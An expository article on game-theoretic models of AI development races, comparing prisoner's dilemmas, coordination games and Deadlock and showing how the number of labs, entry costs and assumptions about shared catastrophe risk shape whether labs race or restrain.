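# Prisoner's dilemmas in AI development races, and how entry costs turn many-player races into oligopolies

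## What the models assume and what a prisoner's dilemma is

In an AI development race, countries or frontier labs each try to build more capable artificial intelligence before the others do. Frontier labs are organisations such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that develop models at or near the highest capability reached so far. For about a decade, researchers have analysed these races with game theory, the mathematics of situations in which the result of one party's choice depends on what others choose. They start from the observation that a lab that moves faster keeps the reward for arriving early, while the danger its haste creates, such as a loss of control over a powerful system, falls partly on everybody else. The part that falls on others, which the lab therefore ignores, is called the hazard externality.

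In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for pacing, or slowing the growth of AI capability so that safety work can keep up. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) describe one obstacle in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*: each firm may reason that if it slows down, a rival will press ahead. The seriousness of this obstacle may depend on the number of rivals, and few firms can afford to compete at the frontier. Modellers disagree about whether having few rivals makes restraint easier.

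### The parts of a game

Most of the models take the form that *Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951) set out. A game has players, a set of strategies for each player, and a payoff function for each player, which assigns a number to every combination of strategies. In the simplest race models, a lab has two strategies. It can restrain itself, developing more slowly and safely, or speed up, developing faster with less safety. Its payoff combines everything it cares about into one number, typically profit or strategic advantage minus its own share of the expected harm.

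Nash assumed that each player acts without collaborating or communicating with the others. He contrasted this with cooperative games, in which players form coalitions and an umpire enforces their agreements. A common rule, meaning a limit on development speed that binds every lab, would need something like that umpire.

A strategy is dominant when it gives a player more than any alternative would, whatever the others do, so the player doesn't need to guess its rivals' plans. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and strategies has at least one equilibrium if players may randomise. If every player has a dominant strategy, the only equilibrium is the one in which they all use it. Some other games have several equilibria. In a coordination game, for example,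 mutual restraint and mutual speeding up are both equilibria, but restraint is better for everyone. An equilibrium can therefore be an outcome that every player dislikes.

### The prisoner's dilemma

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher tried out the best-known example at the RAND Corporation in early 1950. Albert Tucker came up with the story about prisoners to explain the idea to psychologists, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997). A prosecutor holds two suspects in separate cells. If one confesses and the other stays silent, the one who confesses goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole. If both stay silent, both get token sentences. Each suspect is better off confessing whatever the other does, yet both are worse off if they both confess than if they both stay silent.

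In a race between two labs, holding back is like staying silent (cooperation), and speeding up is like confessing (defection). Each lab gets one of four payoffs, which have conventional names.

| | The other lab restrains | The other lab speeds up |
|---|---|---|
| **This lab restrains** | R, the reward | S, the sucker's payoff |
| **This lab speeds up** | T, the temptation | P, the punishment |

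The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. A lab does better by speeding up whether its rival restrains itself (T > R) or speeds up too (P > S), so speeding up is dominant and mutual speeding up is the only equilibrium. The dilemma is that both labs would have preferred mutual restraint (R > P).

This argument depends only on the order of the payoffs, and each lab needs to know only its own payoffs. Reassurance is useless in a single play of the game. Even if a lab were certain that its rival would hold back, it would still speed up, because T is larger than R. In a coordination game, that certainty would be enough for it to hold back too.

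If R and P change places, so that both labs prefer mutual speeding up to mutual restraint, speeding up is still dominant, but it no longer leaves both labs worse off than restraint would. The online essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* calls this case "Deadlock". People discussing races can easily miss the difference, because in both cases an outside observer sees everyone going as fast as they can.

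### Five labs and two labs

An example with more players shows how the number of labs can decide which of these games they are in. Suppose that each lab that speeds up gains 3 and imposes a harm of 1 on every lab, itself included. A lab that restrains itself gains nothing but still suffers the harm from the others. With five labs, the payoffs to any one of them are these:

| Other labs speeding up | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
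|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **This lab restrains** | 0 | −1 | −2 | −3 | −4 |
| **This lab speeds up** | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |

In every column, speeding up leaves a lab 2 better off than restraint, because it gains 3 and loses 1 as its own share of the harm it causes. So all five speed up and each ends with −2 (P), although each would have had 0 (R) if all had held back. A lone speeder gets 2 (T) and a lone restrainer gets −4 (S). This is a prisoner's dilemma because T > R > P > S.

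With two labs and the same numbers, speeding up is still dominant, but there is no dilemma. If both labs speed up, each gains 3 and loses 2, for a net of +1, which is better than the 0 from mutual restraint. With three labs, mutual speeding up and mutual restraint both give 0, so the dilemma begins with four labs.

In general, if each of n labs gets a private gain g from speeding up, and doing so harms every lab, itself included, by h, then speeding up is dominant when g > h. Every lab is worse off when all of them speed up than when none do if g < nh. A prisoner's dilemma requires both conditions, so the private gain must exceed the harm to the lab itself but be less than the total harm to all the labs (h < g < nh).

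Some definitions for games with many players are stricter. One from Molander, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, also requires that each switch from defection to cooperation raise the sum of all payoffs. The five-lab race meets this requirement because a lab that switches to restraint loses 2 while each of the four others gains 1, so the total rises by 2. In the two-lab race, the lab that switches still loses 2 but its only rival gains 1, so the total falls.

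These calculations count only harm to the labs. The table leaves out what the public would lose in a catastrophe, and two labs in a Deadlock may be doing very well at the public's expense.

The two-lab result also depends on an assumption about how harm scales. In the example, a lab that speeds up does the same damage to each lab however many there are, so its total damage grows with the number of labs. If it instead did a fixed total harm of 5, split evenly among all the labs including itself, nothing would change with five labs, since each would still bear 1. With two labs, each would bear 2.5. Each lab would still do better by speeding up, because it would gain 3 and bear only 2.5 of the harm it caused. But if both sped up, each would get 3 − 5 = −2, so they would again be in a prisoner's dilemma. A lab would hold back only if it had no rivals, because it would then bear all 5 itself.

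Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, solves a much fuller model under both kinds of assumption. When each lab carries an equal fraction of a fixed industry-wide hazard, extra labs make every lab race harder. When each lab adds a fixed hazard of its own, labs can slow down as rivals join, although total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated. There is a similar, older argument about public goods, where contributing to something everyone enjoys corresponds to restraint. The usual account is that a larger group divides the benefit of each contribution more ways, so the temptation to contribute nothing grows. Brennan and Brooks, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites, think that in realistic cases the temptation does not depend on the size of the group and grows with the number who are already contributing.

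### What speed and safety stand for

Labs come closest to directly controlling their speed when they allocate compute, which is the chips, data centres and electricity used to develop AI. Gan divides compute among three uses that draw on the same chips: serving customers, capability research (training stronger models) and safety research (making models less likely to cause harm). In Gan's full-speed scenario, capability research gets half of the compute, safety research gets 5 percent, and serving customers gets the rest.

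Other modellers define these terms differently. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) have firms split scarce resources between speed and safety. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) give each country a baseline strategy and an accelerated one that puts less weight on reducing risk. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) model the choice of when to deploy a system. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, speed ranges from zero, a pause, to one, a full race, and firms have no control over safety. The safety threshold, which might represent alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend) or the preparedness of institutions, rises at a constant rate, and danger begins when the more capable firm's capability exceeds it.

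Restraint can likewise mean different things. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) lists several rules for slowing a frontier lab. Under one, the lab temporarily stops improving its most capable models and uses all its compute to serve customers. Under another, it slows just enough to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below a ceiling and moves the freed compute into safety research. Both count as restraint in a two-strategy game, but only the second adds safety research.

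Going slower also does not always reduce danger. In Gan's model, a slower lab knows more about safety when it reaches each level of capability, but it also spends more months exposed to the risks of that level. If labs learned nothing about safety during those extra months, then with Gan's baseline numbers neither racing labs nor labs under a common rule would choose to slow down. A model in which restraint always lowers risk therefore assumes that the learning outweighs the exposure. That assumption is plausible, but it depends on research productivity, which game theory cannot determine.

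### Where the number of labs comes from

An oligopoly is a market with so few firms that each must take the others' reactions into account. A wheat farmer can plant without considering how the farmer next door will respond, but if there are only three frontier labs, each must consider how the other two will respond when it plans a major release.

Entry cost is what a new lab must spend on chips, researchers, training runs and other needs before it can compete at the frontier. A sunk cost is spending that the lab cannot recover if it leaves the race. The two overlap, but not all of the entry cost is sunk. A lab that quits can sell a data centre for at least part of what it paid, but it cannot recover the money it spent training a model that nobody wants.

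Entry costs and sunk costs affect decisions at different moments. Before entering, a firm compares the whole cost with the profit it expects. In the model of *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025), a second developer enters only if it would win the customer and its operating profit would justify the fixed cost of entry. Once a firm has paid, the part of the cost it cannot recover no longer affects its decisions. In *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (2026), providers pay for development when they enter, regardless of later sales, and a sole entrant then sets the price that maximizes its operating profit. By the same logic, a lab may stay in a race it would not have joined had it foreseen the returns.

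Many race models leave all this out and fix the number of players in advance. Abraham and colleagues study two countries, and Fudenberg and Koh study two firms. Gan starts with three labs and then varies the number. This isolates how one more rival changes the others' incentives, but it cannot explain why there are three labs rather than thirty.

In the other family of models, entry costs determine how many firms compete. Firms keep joining until one more would not earn back its entry cost. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) defines its free-entry equilibrium this way, though it concerns firms that automate jobs rather than labs in a race. Suppose labs share an operating profit of 12 equally and each pays 3.5 to enter. Three labs earn 4 each and cover the cost, but a fourth would reduce each lab's share to 3, so it stays out. If the entry cost rises to 5, only two labs enter.

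*Market Structure and Innovation* (Loury, 1979), an early model of rivalry in research and development, already included a section on competitive entry. Allowing entry changes the effect of a policy. If the number of labs is fixed, a larger prize can only alter how hard they race, but with free entry it can also attract new labs. A safety subsidy that makes the business more profitable might do the same.

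### What each kind of evidence can establish

A theorist can prove that a conclusion follows from stated assumptions. The condition h < g < nh holds for any numbers, and confirming it doesn't require observing a lab. Putting realistic-looking figures into a model does not settle whether real labs have payoffs of that shape. In Gan's model, three racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe on the way. Both figures are inputs that Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and presents as illustrative. The model's informative results are its comparisons between cases.

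Experimenters set the payoffs and watch what people do. In the first such test, Flood and Dresher had two colleagues play a prisoner's dilemma a hundred times in a row, and the pair did not always defect, contrary to the simple prediction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nash replied that this did not show defection to be irrational in a game played once. Whether game theory can predict human behaviour at all remains a philosophical question, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* devotes much of its discussion to it.

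An experiment is informative about AI labs only to the extent that its payoffs resemble theirs. In the race game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Domingos and Han, 2026), a Safe choice moves a player one step and an Unsafe choice one and a half. The player who is ahead at the end wins a prize, but a player who wins or ties may lose everything, with a probability that depends on how often that player chose Unsafe. Within each round, Unsafe dominates Safe, as in a prisoner's dilemma. But two players who both choose Unsafe don't harm each other within the round, and the later risk is private. The game therefore includes the incentive to arrive early, since a head start reduces rivals' chances of winning the prize, but leaves out the hazard externality, which is the risk that one player's unsafe choices impose on others. *Humans Are More Diverse*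 (2026) has language models play the same game and extends it to more than two companies, keeping the risk private.

Observers of the industry can count labs, track their spending and record whether any of them slowed down, but it is harder to work out causes from these records. *Where Are We in the Competition-Innovation Debate?*, a survey of research on competition policy, warns that market structure and innovation are "simultaneously determined". Having only a handful of labs may lead them to race hard, or racing may have reduced their number by making the frontier too expensive for anyone else. Observers also can't tell from the labs' conduct which game they are playing. Labs that all speed up could be in a prisoner's dilemma, where a common rule would leave every one of them better off, or in a coordination game, where credible assurances might be enough. They could also be in a Deadlock,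 where they would have no reason of their own to want a rule or assurances.

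## Two-player models of the race

The racers' behaviour alone doesn't show which game they are playing, so modellers ask what stakes and risks would produce each one. The simplest models have two players. Abraham and two colleagues at the RAND Corporation built one to represent the United States and China racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all tasks of economic or military importance. Other modellers' assumptions lead to a moratorium, a rush to deploy, or mutual sabotage.

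### The RAND model

Two countries each choose between restraint and speeding up, without seeing the other's choice. Exactly one of them will develop AGI. The winner receives A and the loser receives B, which is above zero because the loser can still adopt the technology. If both countries make the same choice, each wins with probability one half. If only one speeds up, the slower country wins with probability x, which is less than one half. If at least one country speeds up, both lose c, the expected harm from a catastrophe such as a loss of control or a war between great powers.

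These are the expected payoffs to one of the countries:

| | The rival restrains | The rival speeds up |
|---|---|---|
| **This country restrains** | 0.5A + 0.5B | xA + (1 − x)B − c |
| **This country speeds up** | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 0.5A + 0.5B − c |

Suppose first that the rival restrains itself. A country that speeds up raises its chance of winning from 0.5 to 1 − x, an increase of 0.5 − x. Winning is worth A − B more than losing, so this increase is worth (0.5 − x)(A − B) to the country. Speeding up also lowers its payoff by c, so it speeds up if (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c.

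If the rival speeds up, the country can raise its chance from x to 0.5 by doing the same, which is the same increase and gain as before. Its speeding up adds nothing to c, which the rival has already imposed on both of them. The country's best reply is therefore to speed up too, however large c is.

Both countries would rather both hold back than both speed up, since the two outcomes differ only by c. So the race is a prisoner's dilemma when (0.5 − x)(A − B) exceeds c and a coordination game when it is less than c.

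Take A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25. The gain from speeding up is 0.25 × 8 = 2. A cost of 1 is below that gain and a cost of 3 is above it:

| | c = 1 | c = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| **Both restrain** | 6 / 6 | 6 / 6 |
| **One speeds up (faster / slower)** | 7 / 3 | 5 / 1 |
| **Both speed up** | 5 / 5 | 3 / 3 |

With c = 1, a country gets 7 instead of 6 by abandoning mutual restraint, so restraint collapses. With c = 3, it would get 5 instead of 6, so it has no reason to speed up unless it expects its rival to do so. In that case, speeding up gets it 3 instead of 1.

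Both countries may therefore race even in a coordination game if they don't trust each other enough. A country that restrains itself always gives up the gain of 2, and it avoids c only if its rival holds back too. Restraint is the better bet when the probability that the rival holds back is greater than the gain divided by c. That probability must be above two-thirds when c = 3, but only above 10 percent when c = 20. In a prisoner's dilemma the ratio is above one, so restraint is the worse bet even for a country that is certain its rival will hold back.

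The rule also assumes that both countries see the danger alike, which Abraham and colleagues list among the model's limitations. Suppose one country puts c at 1 and the other puts it at 3. The first, unworried country speeds up whatever the other does. The worried country, knowing this, speeds up too because it prefers 3 to 1, so one unworried country is enough to start a race.

Another assumption is that arriving first is better than arriving second. If a follower could copy the leader's work cheaply and skip its mistakes, B might exceed A. The gain from speeding up would then be negative, and restraint would be the dominant strategy.

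### Whether the risks add up

The RAND model produces a coordination game only because c is subtracted from each country's payoff once, however many countries speed up. If each racing country added its own c, joining a race would reduce payoffs by as much as starting one. In the example with c = 3, a country facing a fast rival would then get 1 by holding back and 0 by speeding up, so holding back would be the dominant strategy. With c = 1, the game would still be a prisoner's dilemma, but a slightly worse one, because each country would get 4 instead of 5 if both sped up.

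Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, compares the two assumptions. Two players each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement, in which each AI system designs a better successor. A player who starts the process gains 1, and the process does expected damage r to both players. Suppose the damage adds up when both start. If r is below one half, the game is a Deadlock, in which both players start and are better off than if neither had. If r is between one half and one, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, which matches the earlier condition h < g < nh with n = 2, g = 1 and h = r. If r is above one, a player who starts the process loses more than it gains, so neither starts.

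In Conitzer's game, the prisoner's dilemma disappears if the two players' damage does not add up. The game is then a Deadlock when the damage is below one and a coordination game when it is above one. Damage doesn't add up in the RAND model either, but that model still has a prisoner's dilemma because the countries compete for a prize. Each speeds up partly to take winning chances from the other, and when both do so their efforts cancel out. In Conitzer's game, neither player's gain comes at the other's expense.

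The right assumption depends on what causes the catastrophe. If self-improving AI always escapes control, or never does, a second attempt adds no danger to the first. If each project runs a separate risk of an accident, the total risk is close to the sum of the individual risks when those are small. Conitzer thinks the real situation is somewhere between these cases. In the RAND example, holding back would be the best reply to a racing rival only if the second racer added more than 2 to the shared loss.

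Conitzer also asks why anyone would end up in the bad equilibrium of a coordination game when not starting seems the natural default, and suggests that the reason could be habit. In one example, two neighbours share a house that may be extremely flammable. Neither would light a large candle if living there alone, but each sees little point in abstaining while the other lights one, since the whole house would burn anyway. They could end up both lighting large candles because they had always lit small ones, which were harmless. Similarly, AI developers may expect one another to go ahead with dangerous systems because they have all gone ahead with weaker ones.

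### When the race takes many rounds

Countries can revise their choices as a race goes on, and this repetition can support restraint because a country that defects today may face retaliation tomorrow. The threat of retaliation doesn't work if both countries know which round is the last. Neither can be punished after that round, so both defect in it. Since both will defect in the last round whatever happens before it, they also defect in the round before, and so on back to the start. When there is no known end, sufficiently patient countries can keep cooperating.

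AGI fits neither case neatly, because its arrival ends the game at a time nobody knows in advance. Abraham and colleagues therefore suppose that each round passes without AGI with probability p. After such a round, each country collects an interim return from its ordinary AI progress and the race continues. Call this return vR if both restrain themselves, vP if both speed up, and vT for a country that speeds up alone. The countries follow a "grim trigger" strategy: both hold back until one speeds up, and from then on both speed up for good. Rearranged, the condition for restraint to last is

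c + [p/(1 − p)](vR − vP) > (1 − p)(0.5 − x)(A − B) + p(vT − vP).

The left side is what a country loses by defecting. The country makes the cost c unavoidable, and for the p/(1 − p) rounds that the race is expected to continue, it receives the interim returns from both countries speeding up instead of those from both holding back. The right side is what the country gains. It has better odds of winning if AGI arrives in the round in which it defects, and it gets one round of extra interim return if AGI does not arrive then.

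If all the interim returns are equal, only c and the better odds matter. In the example with c = 1, which was a prisoner's dilemma when played once, restraint lasts if 1 > 2(1 − p), that is, if AGI has less than a 50 percent chance of arriving in any round. If the chance were 80 percent, a defector would gain 1.6 and lose 1. Restraint is thus harder to keep up when AGI seems close. The model holds p fixed, so it does not show what countries would do if they could foresee AGI getting close. They might defect well before then.

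A round here is the time a country needs to notice that its rival has sped up and to respond. Faster detection shortens the rounds, so AGI is less likely to arrive before the country can retaliate. Abraham and colleagues stress verification because a country can't punish a defection it hasn't detected.

Interim returns can also undermine restraint. When AGI is far off, they matter most, and restraint is sustainable only if holding back together yields more per round than speeding up together. Suppose speeding up together yields 0.2 more per round and p is 0.9, so the race is expected to last nine more rounds. By holding back, each country then forgoes 1.8 in returns, which is more than the 1 it saves through lower risk. This case is plausible for companies, which sell each improved model during the race.

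### The case against calling it a prisoner's dilemma

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an online essay by a philosophy teacher, uses a similar game to argue that the race is usually mislabeled as a prisoner's dilemma. Each side either builds superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, or pauses. If neither builds, both get 0. If only one builds, it wins. If both build, each has an even chance of winning. Winning is worth 1 and losing is worth −1, but with probability q the winner loses control of its system, and then both sides suffer a catastrophe k times as bad as winning is good.

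A side whose rival has paused can expect (1 − q) − qk from building. This is negative when q is greater than 1/(1 + k), which makes the race a coordination game. If catastrophe is 9 times as bad as victory is good (k = 9), the threshold is a 10 percent chance of catastrophe. If it is 99 times as bad (k = 99), the threshold is 1 percent. The essay is partly a reply to the commentator Hunter Ash, who wrote that deterrence would fail unless the chance of doom was well above 50 percent. In this model, that would be true only if catastrophe were no worse than victory is good.

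The essay and the RAND paper disagree less than their titles suggest. Both models are prisoner's dilemmas when the danger is small relative to the prize and coordination games when it is large. The essay's conclusion assumes that decision-makers consider catastrophe many times worse than victory is good. The author notes that Dario Amodei and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, have both put the probability of catastrophe at 10 percent or more, but these are estimates of q and not of k. A commenter pointed out that a leader who expects superintelligence to prevent their own death from ageing may value victory very highly.

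Ash emphasised how terrible it would be to lose. In the essay's model, the cost of losing does not change where the crossover from prisoner's dilemma to coordination game comes, because a side can lose only if its rival builds, and in that case building is the best reply anyway. But a higher cost of losing can make a treaty harder to reach, because each side must be more confident that its rival will pause. With k = 9 and q = 20 percent, a side should pause if it is more than 44 percent sure that its rival will. If defeat were three times as bad as victory is good, it would have to be about 62 percent sure.

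The author concludes that an agreement would need verification and assurance but, strictly speaking, no enforcement, because neither side would want to break it while the other complied. This conclusion is secure only when the danger is well above the crossover. If the danger is exactly 10 percent and k = 9, pausing makes sense for a side only if it is certain that its rival will pause too.

Katja Grace, who writes for the AI Impacts blog, goes further in *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026), arguing that the situation is not clearly an arms race because going fast is not clearly good even for the self-interest of those who do it. People's decision to race doesn't show that it benefits them, since they may have misjudged the prize. In Conitzer's game, this corresponds to adding risks with r above one, where a player who understood the payoffs would hold back whatever the other did.

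### A front-runner and a laggard

In all these games the two sides are equally strong. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) give one state a lead in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* and find that it may pause even while its rival races. Each state either races to superintelligence, with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses to maximise safety, with no risk if it wins. They base the 15 percent on surveys of AI researchers. A safe victory is worth 1, and C is the harm from losing control. C can exceed the value of victory, which the earlier model of AI races they build on did not allow.

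Pausing reduces a state's chance of winning. The size of the reduction depends on technological uncertainty, which determines how far luck can outweigh effort. In one case, where uncertainty is low and the winner takes everything, a state that races while an equal rival pauses has an 82 percent chance of winning. When uncertainty is twice as high, that chance falls to 68 percent and cutting corners is less tempting.

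The formulas in their appendix give the values of C at which the states change their behaviour. In the low-uncertainty case with two equal states, both race if C is below about 1.6. Between 1.6 and 8.9 they are in a coordination game, and above 8.9 each pauses whatever the other does. If one state is far enough ahead to have an 88 percent chance of winning when both make the same choice, the pattern changes:

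| Cost of losing control, relative to a safe victory | Front-runner | Laggard |
|---|---|---|
| **Below about 1.4** | Races | Races |
| **About 1.4 to 3.6** | Pauses | Races |
| **Above about 3.6** | Pauses | Pauses |

The front-runner pauses first because it will probably win anyway and would rather win safely. The laggard has little chance of winning unless it cuts corners, so it pauses only if it fears catastrophe more. Once C passes 3.6, both pause without needing to trust each other, whereas equal rivals at the same C would still need trust. Roussel and colleagues therefore find that states are most tempted to race when they are evenly matched.

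The result depends on the assumption that only the winner's choice determines the risk. In the RAND model, a country that holds back while its rival speeds up bears c in full even if it wins. In the present model, a front-runner that holds back and still wins prevents the catastrophe. The assumption makes sense if the first superintelligence shuts out all later ones, but it is doubtful if a reckless loser can finish its own system afterwards. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that such a race would change both the risk and the states' choices.

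Their pause also requires less sacrifice than the word "moratorium" suggests. When both states pause, one of them still wins the full prize and the front-runner keeps its 88 percent chance of winning, so the pause is really a slow and perfectly safe race. Under an actual ban, nobody would collect the prize while the ban lasted, and the front-runner would give up much more.

Roussel and colleagues add that states may be starting to see losing control as worse than they used to. They cite opinion polls, open letters and the Bletchley Declaration, a statement about AI risks that 28 countries signed in 2023. This evidence suggests that concern has grown, but it doesn't measure C, which represents how governments weigh a catastrophe against victory.

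### When a larger catastrophe deters nobody

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2026), a paper first circulated in December 2025, David Tan comes close to the opposite conclusion. Two players decide when to deploy AGI. The one that deploys first, the leader, pays an investment cost I. With probability π the system is aligned and is worth V, of which the follower gets a share s. Otherwise both players suffer a ruinous loss D. Their expected payoffs are

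Leader: (1 − s)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: sπV − (1 − π)D.

The expected loss (1 − π)D appears in both lines, so it doesn't affect the choice between leading and following. A player prefers to lead once V exceeds I/[π(1 − 2s)]. But the leader's payoff is positive only if V exceeds [I + (1 − π)D]/[π(1 − s)], which rises with D. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region", in which players deploy even though they expect to lose by it.

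Let I = 1, s = 0, π = 80 percent and D = 20. A player prefers leading to following when V is above 1.25, but deployment is worthwhile only when V is above 6.25. If V is 4, the leader's expected payoff is −1.8 and the follower's is −4, so each player would rather lead, even at a loss. Doubling D to 40 raises the second threshold to 11.25 and leaves the first at 1.25. A larger potential catastrophe therefore widens the range of V in which players deploy at a loss.

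This result assumes that somebody will deploy. A follower needs a leader, so the comparison omits the case in which both players wait and get 0. If the player in the example trusted its rival to wait, it would compare −1.8 with 0 and wait too, and the size of D would matter again. The same cancellation makes speeding up the best reply to speeding up in the RAND model. Tan makes this point when contrasting the two papers, saying that Abraham and colleagues describe players before a race begins, while Tan describes a race already under way, in which each player takes the rival's acceleration for granted.

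Mutual waiting can be fragile even if it is better for both players. If they expect V to rise until deployment becomes worthwhile, each will want to move just before the other, and the other, foreseeing this, will want to move earlier still. Tan does not analyze this process, but derives the thresholds by comparing payoffs at the moment of deployment and leaves the best time to deploy for later research.

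Mistrust of a rival's competence strengthens the incentive to race. If a player in the example thinks its own system has an 80 percent chance of being aligned and its rival's only 70 percent, leading reduces its expected loss by 2, which is 10 percent of D. That is more than the investment cost, so the player would rather lead than follow however little AGI was worth. With this kind of mistrust, a larger D gives players more reason to hurry. Tan therefore doubts that a limited AI disaster would slow the race by alerting people to the danger, unless it led them to change the payoffs.

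Tan considers two such changes. One is a penalty that falls on the leader alone, such as capital that it must deposit beforehand and forfeits if it deploys without safety certification. This breaks the symmetry that cancels D. In Tan's formula, the penalty would have to be 2D to delay deployment until it benefits the two players jointly, and Tan concedes that nobody could deposit twice the cost of a global catastrophe. The other change is to share the prize. With the numbers above, the follower would have to receive about 44 percent of it, and with an equal split neither player would have a reason to get ahead.

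### Sabotage as a third way to compete

The players in these models cannot slow each other down. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China as players that can sabotage each other. When they play once, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Mutual cooperation yields the highest economic growth, but sabotage is the dominant strategy, so each country sabotages the other. This result requires that sabotage leave a country better off whether or not its rival cooperates. A shared limit on speed alone would not be enough to end such a contest, because each country could obey it and still attack the other's projects.

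Root then adds destabilising "wonder weapons" that AGI might make possible, repeated play, and the option of a pre-emptive strike, and finds that each one intensifies the competition. In the RAND model of Abraham and colleagues, by contrast, repeated play can make restraint possible if AGI is unlikely to arrive soon and defectors face punishment. Root finds conditions for cooperation only after adding dangers that build up for both countries, including misuse, the spread of AGI to others, and systems that pursue the wrong goals. These dangers could give both countries an interest in preventing proliferation.

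Whether sabotage is dominant depends on how well it works and what it provokes. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for a RAND project, proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. Resilience bears on Root's starting point because if a country could protect its data centres and models well enough that an attack would barely delay it, its rival would gain little from sabotage and might not risk retaliation.

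## Models in which many teams trade safety for speed

Two older models allow any fixed number of teams, so unlike two-player models, they can show how an additional competitor changes the race. In *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), each team works out its best choice for a single race. In *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), teams copy whatever has worked for others. An extra team usually makes the race more dangerous in both models, though for different reasons, and in *Racing to the Precipice* it can make the race safer under some conditions.

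### One race with one winner

In the race that Armstrong and colleagues describe, each of n teams has a random capability between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works rather than causing a disaster. The other teams' precautions don't affect this probability, because those teams never finish building their AIs.

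A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. µ measures how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. Dropping every precaution adds 1 to a team's score. If µ is 0.5, that is enough to beat any fully careful rival, but if µ is 10, it seldom makes up for a difference in capability.

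Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All teams are then in the same position, so in the symmetric equilibrium they choose the same safety level and each of the n teams wins with probability 1/n. To find that level, consider a team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount d.

Its chance of winning rises by d/µ, however many rivals it has. In a larger field a team is less often the runner-up, but when it is, the leader tends to be closer, and the two effects cancel. Winning instead of losing is worth e times the safety level, so the team gains (d/µ) × e × the safety level. The cut also makes a disaster more likely, but only if this team wins, so it costs d/n. Gain and cost are equal when the safety level is µ/(en). The probability of disaster is therefore

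1 − µ/(en),

or zero if µ is at least en.

With µ = 1 and e = 1, the probability is 50 percent for two teams, 67 percent for three and 80 percent for five. The temptation to cut corners is the same in each case, but a team expects to suffer from its own shortcuts half the time with one rival and only a fifth of the time with four.

The result resembles a prisoner's dilemma. With five teams, each has a one-in-five chance of winning, and the winner's AI works one time in five, so each team's expected payoff is 0.04. If all five had taken full precautions, it would have been 0.2. Extra teams add to the danger only by making the eventual winner more reckless, since only one AI ever gets built.

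### What teams know about their strength

Now suppose each team knows its own capability but not its rivals'. A strong team can take precautions and still expect to win, while a weak team will rarely win, so it loses little by cutting them. In equilibrium, a team's safety level is its capability divided by 1 + e(n − 1), up to the maximum of 1.

When e = 0.5 and µ = 4, a team in a two-team race takes full precautions if its capability is at least 1.5. With five teams, that threshold rises to 3. A team with a capability of 1 chooses a safety level of 0.67 against one rival and 0.33 against four. Every weak team therefore takes more risk when there are five teams, yet the probability of disaster falls from about 4.7 percent to 4.0 percent.

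The risk of disaster falls because the winner of a larger field is likely to be stronger. With two teams, there is a 14 percent chance that neither reaches 1.5, and the winner's risk then averages one-third. With five teams, there is a 24 percent chance that none reaches 3, but the best of them then usually falls only a little short, so its risk averages one-sixth.

More teams reduce the danger only when skill matters much more than risk-taking, teams don't much mind losing and the field is still small. With the same e and µ, the formula gives a risk of about 3 percent for three or four teams, but 6.4 percent for six and 12.5 percent for seven. If enmity is 1 instead of 0.5, the risk rises from 8.3 percent with two teams to 33 percent with five. Armstrong and colleagues therefore favour encouraging teams to merge. They think dividing teams would help only in very specific situations, and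 only if the divided teams did not know each other's capabilities.

When every team knows every capability, the strongest always wins, and its safety level is its lead over the runner-up divided by e, again up to 1. If e is 0.5 and the lead is 0.2, the leader chooses 0.4. To overtake it, the runner-up would have to reduce its own safety level to just below 0.2, so its AI would work slightly less than 20 percent of the time. Letting the leader win is worth 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 to the runner-up, so it doesn't try to overtake. If the leader chose any higher safety level, the runner-up would gain by overtaking. Extra teams reduce the average lead, which is µ/(n + 1), so they always increase the risk in this case.

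The formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| What teams know | e = 1, µ = 1: two teams | e = 1, µ = 1: five teams | e = 0.5, µ = 4: two teams | e = 0.5, µ = 4: five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nobody's capability** | 50% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| **Their own capability** | 67% | 83% | 4.7% | 4.0% |
| **Everyone's capability** | 67% | 83% | 12.0% | 26.5% |

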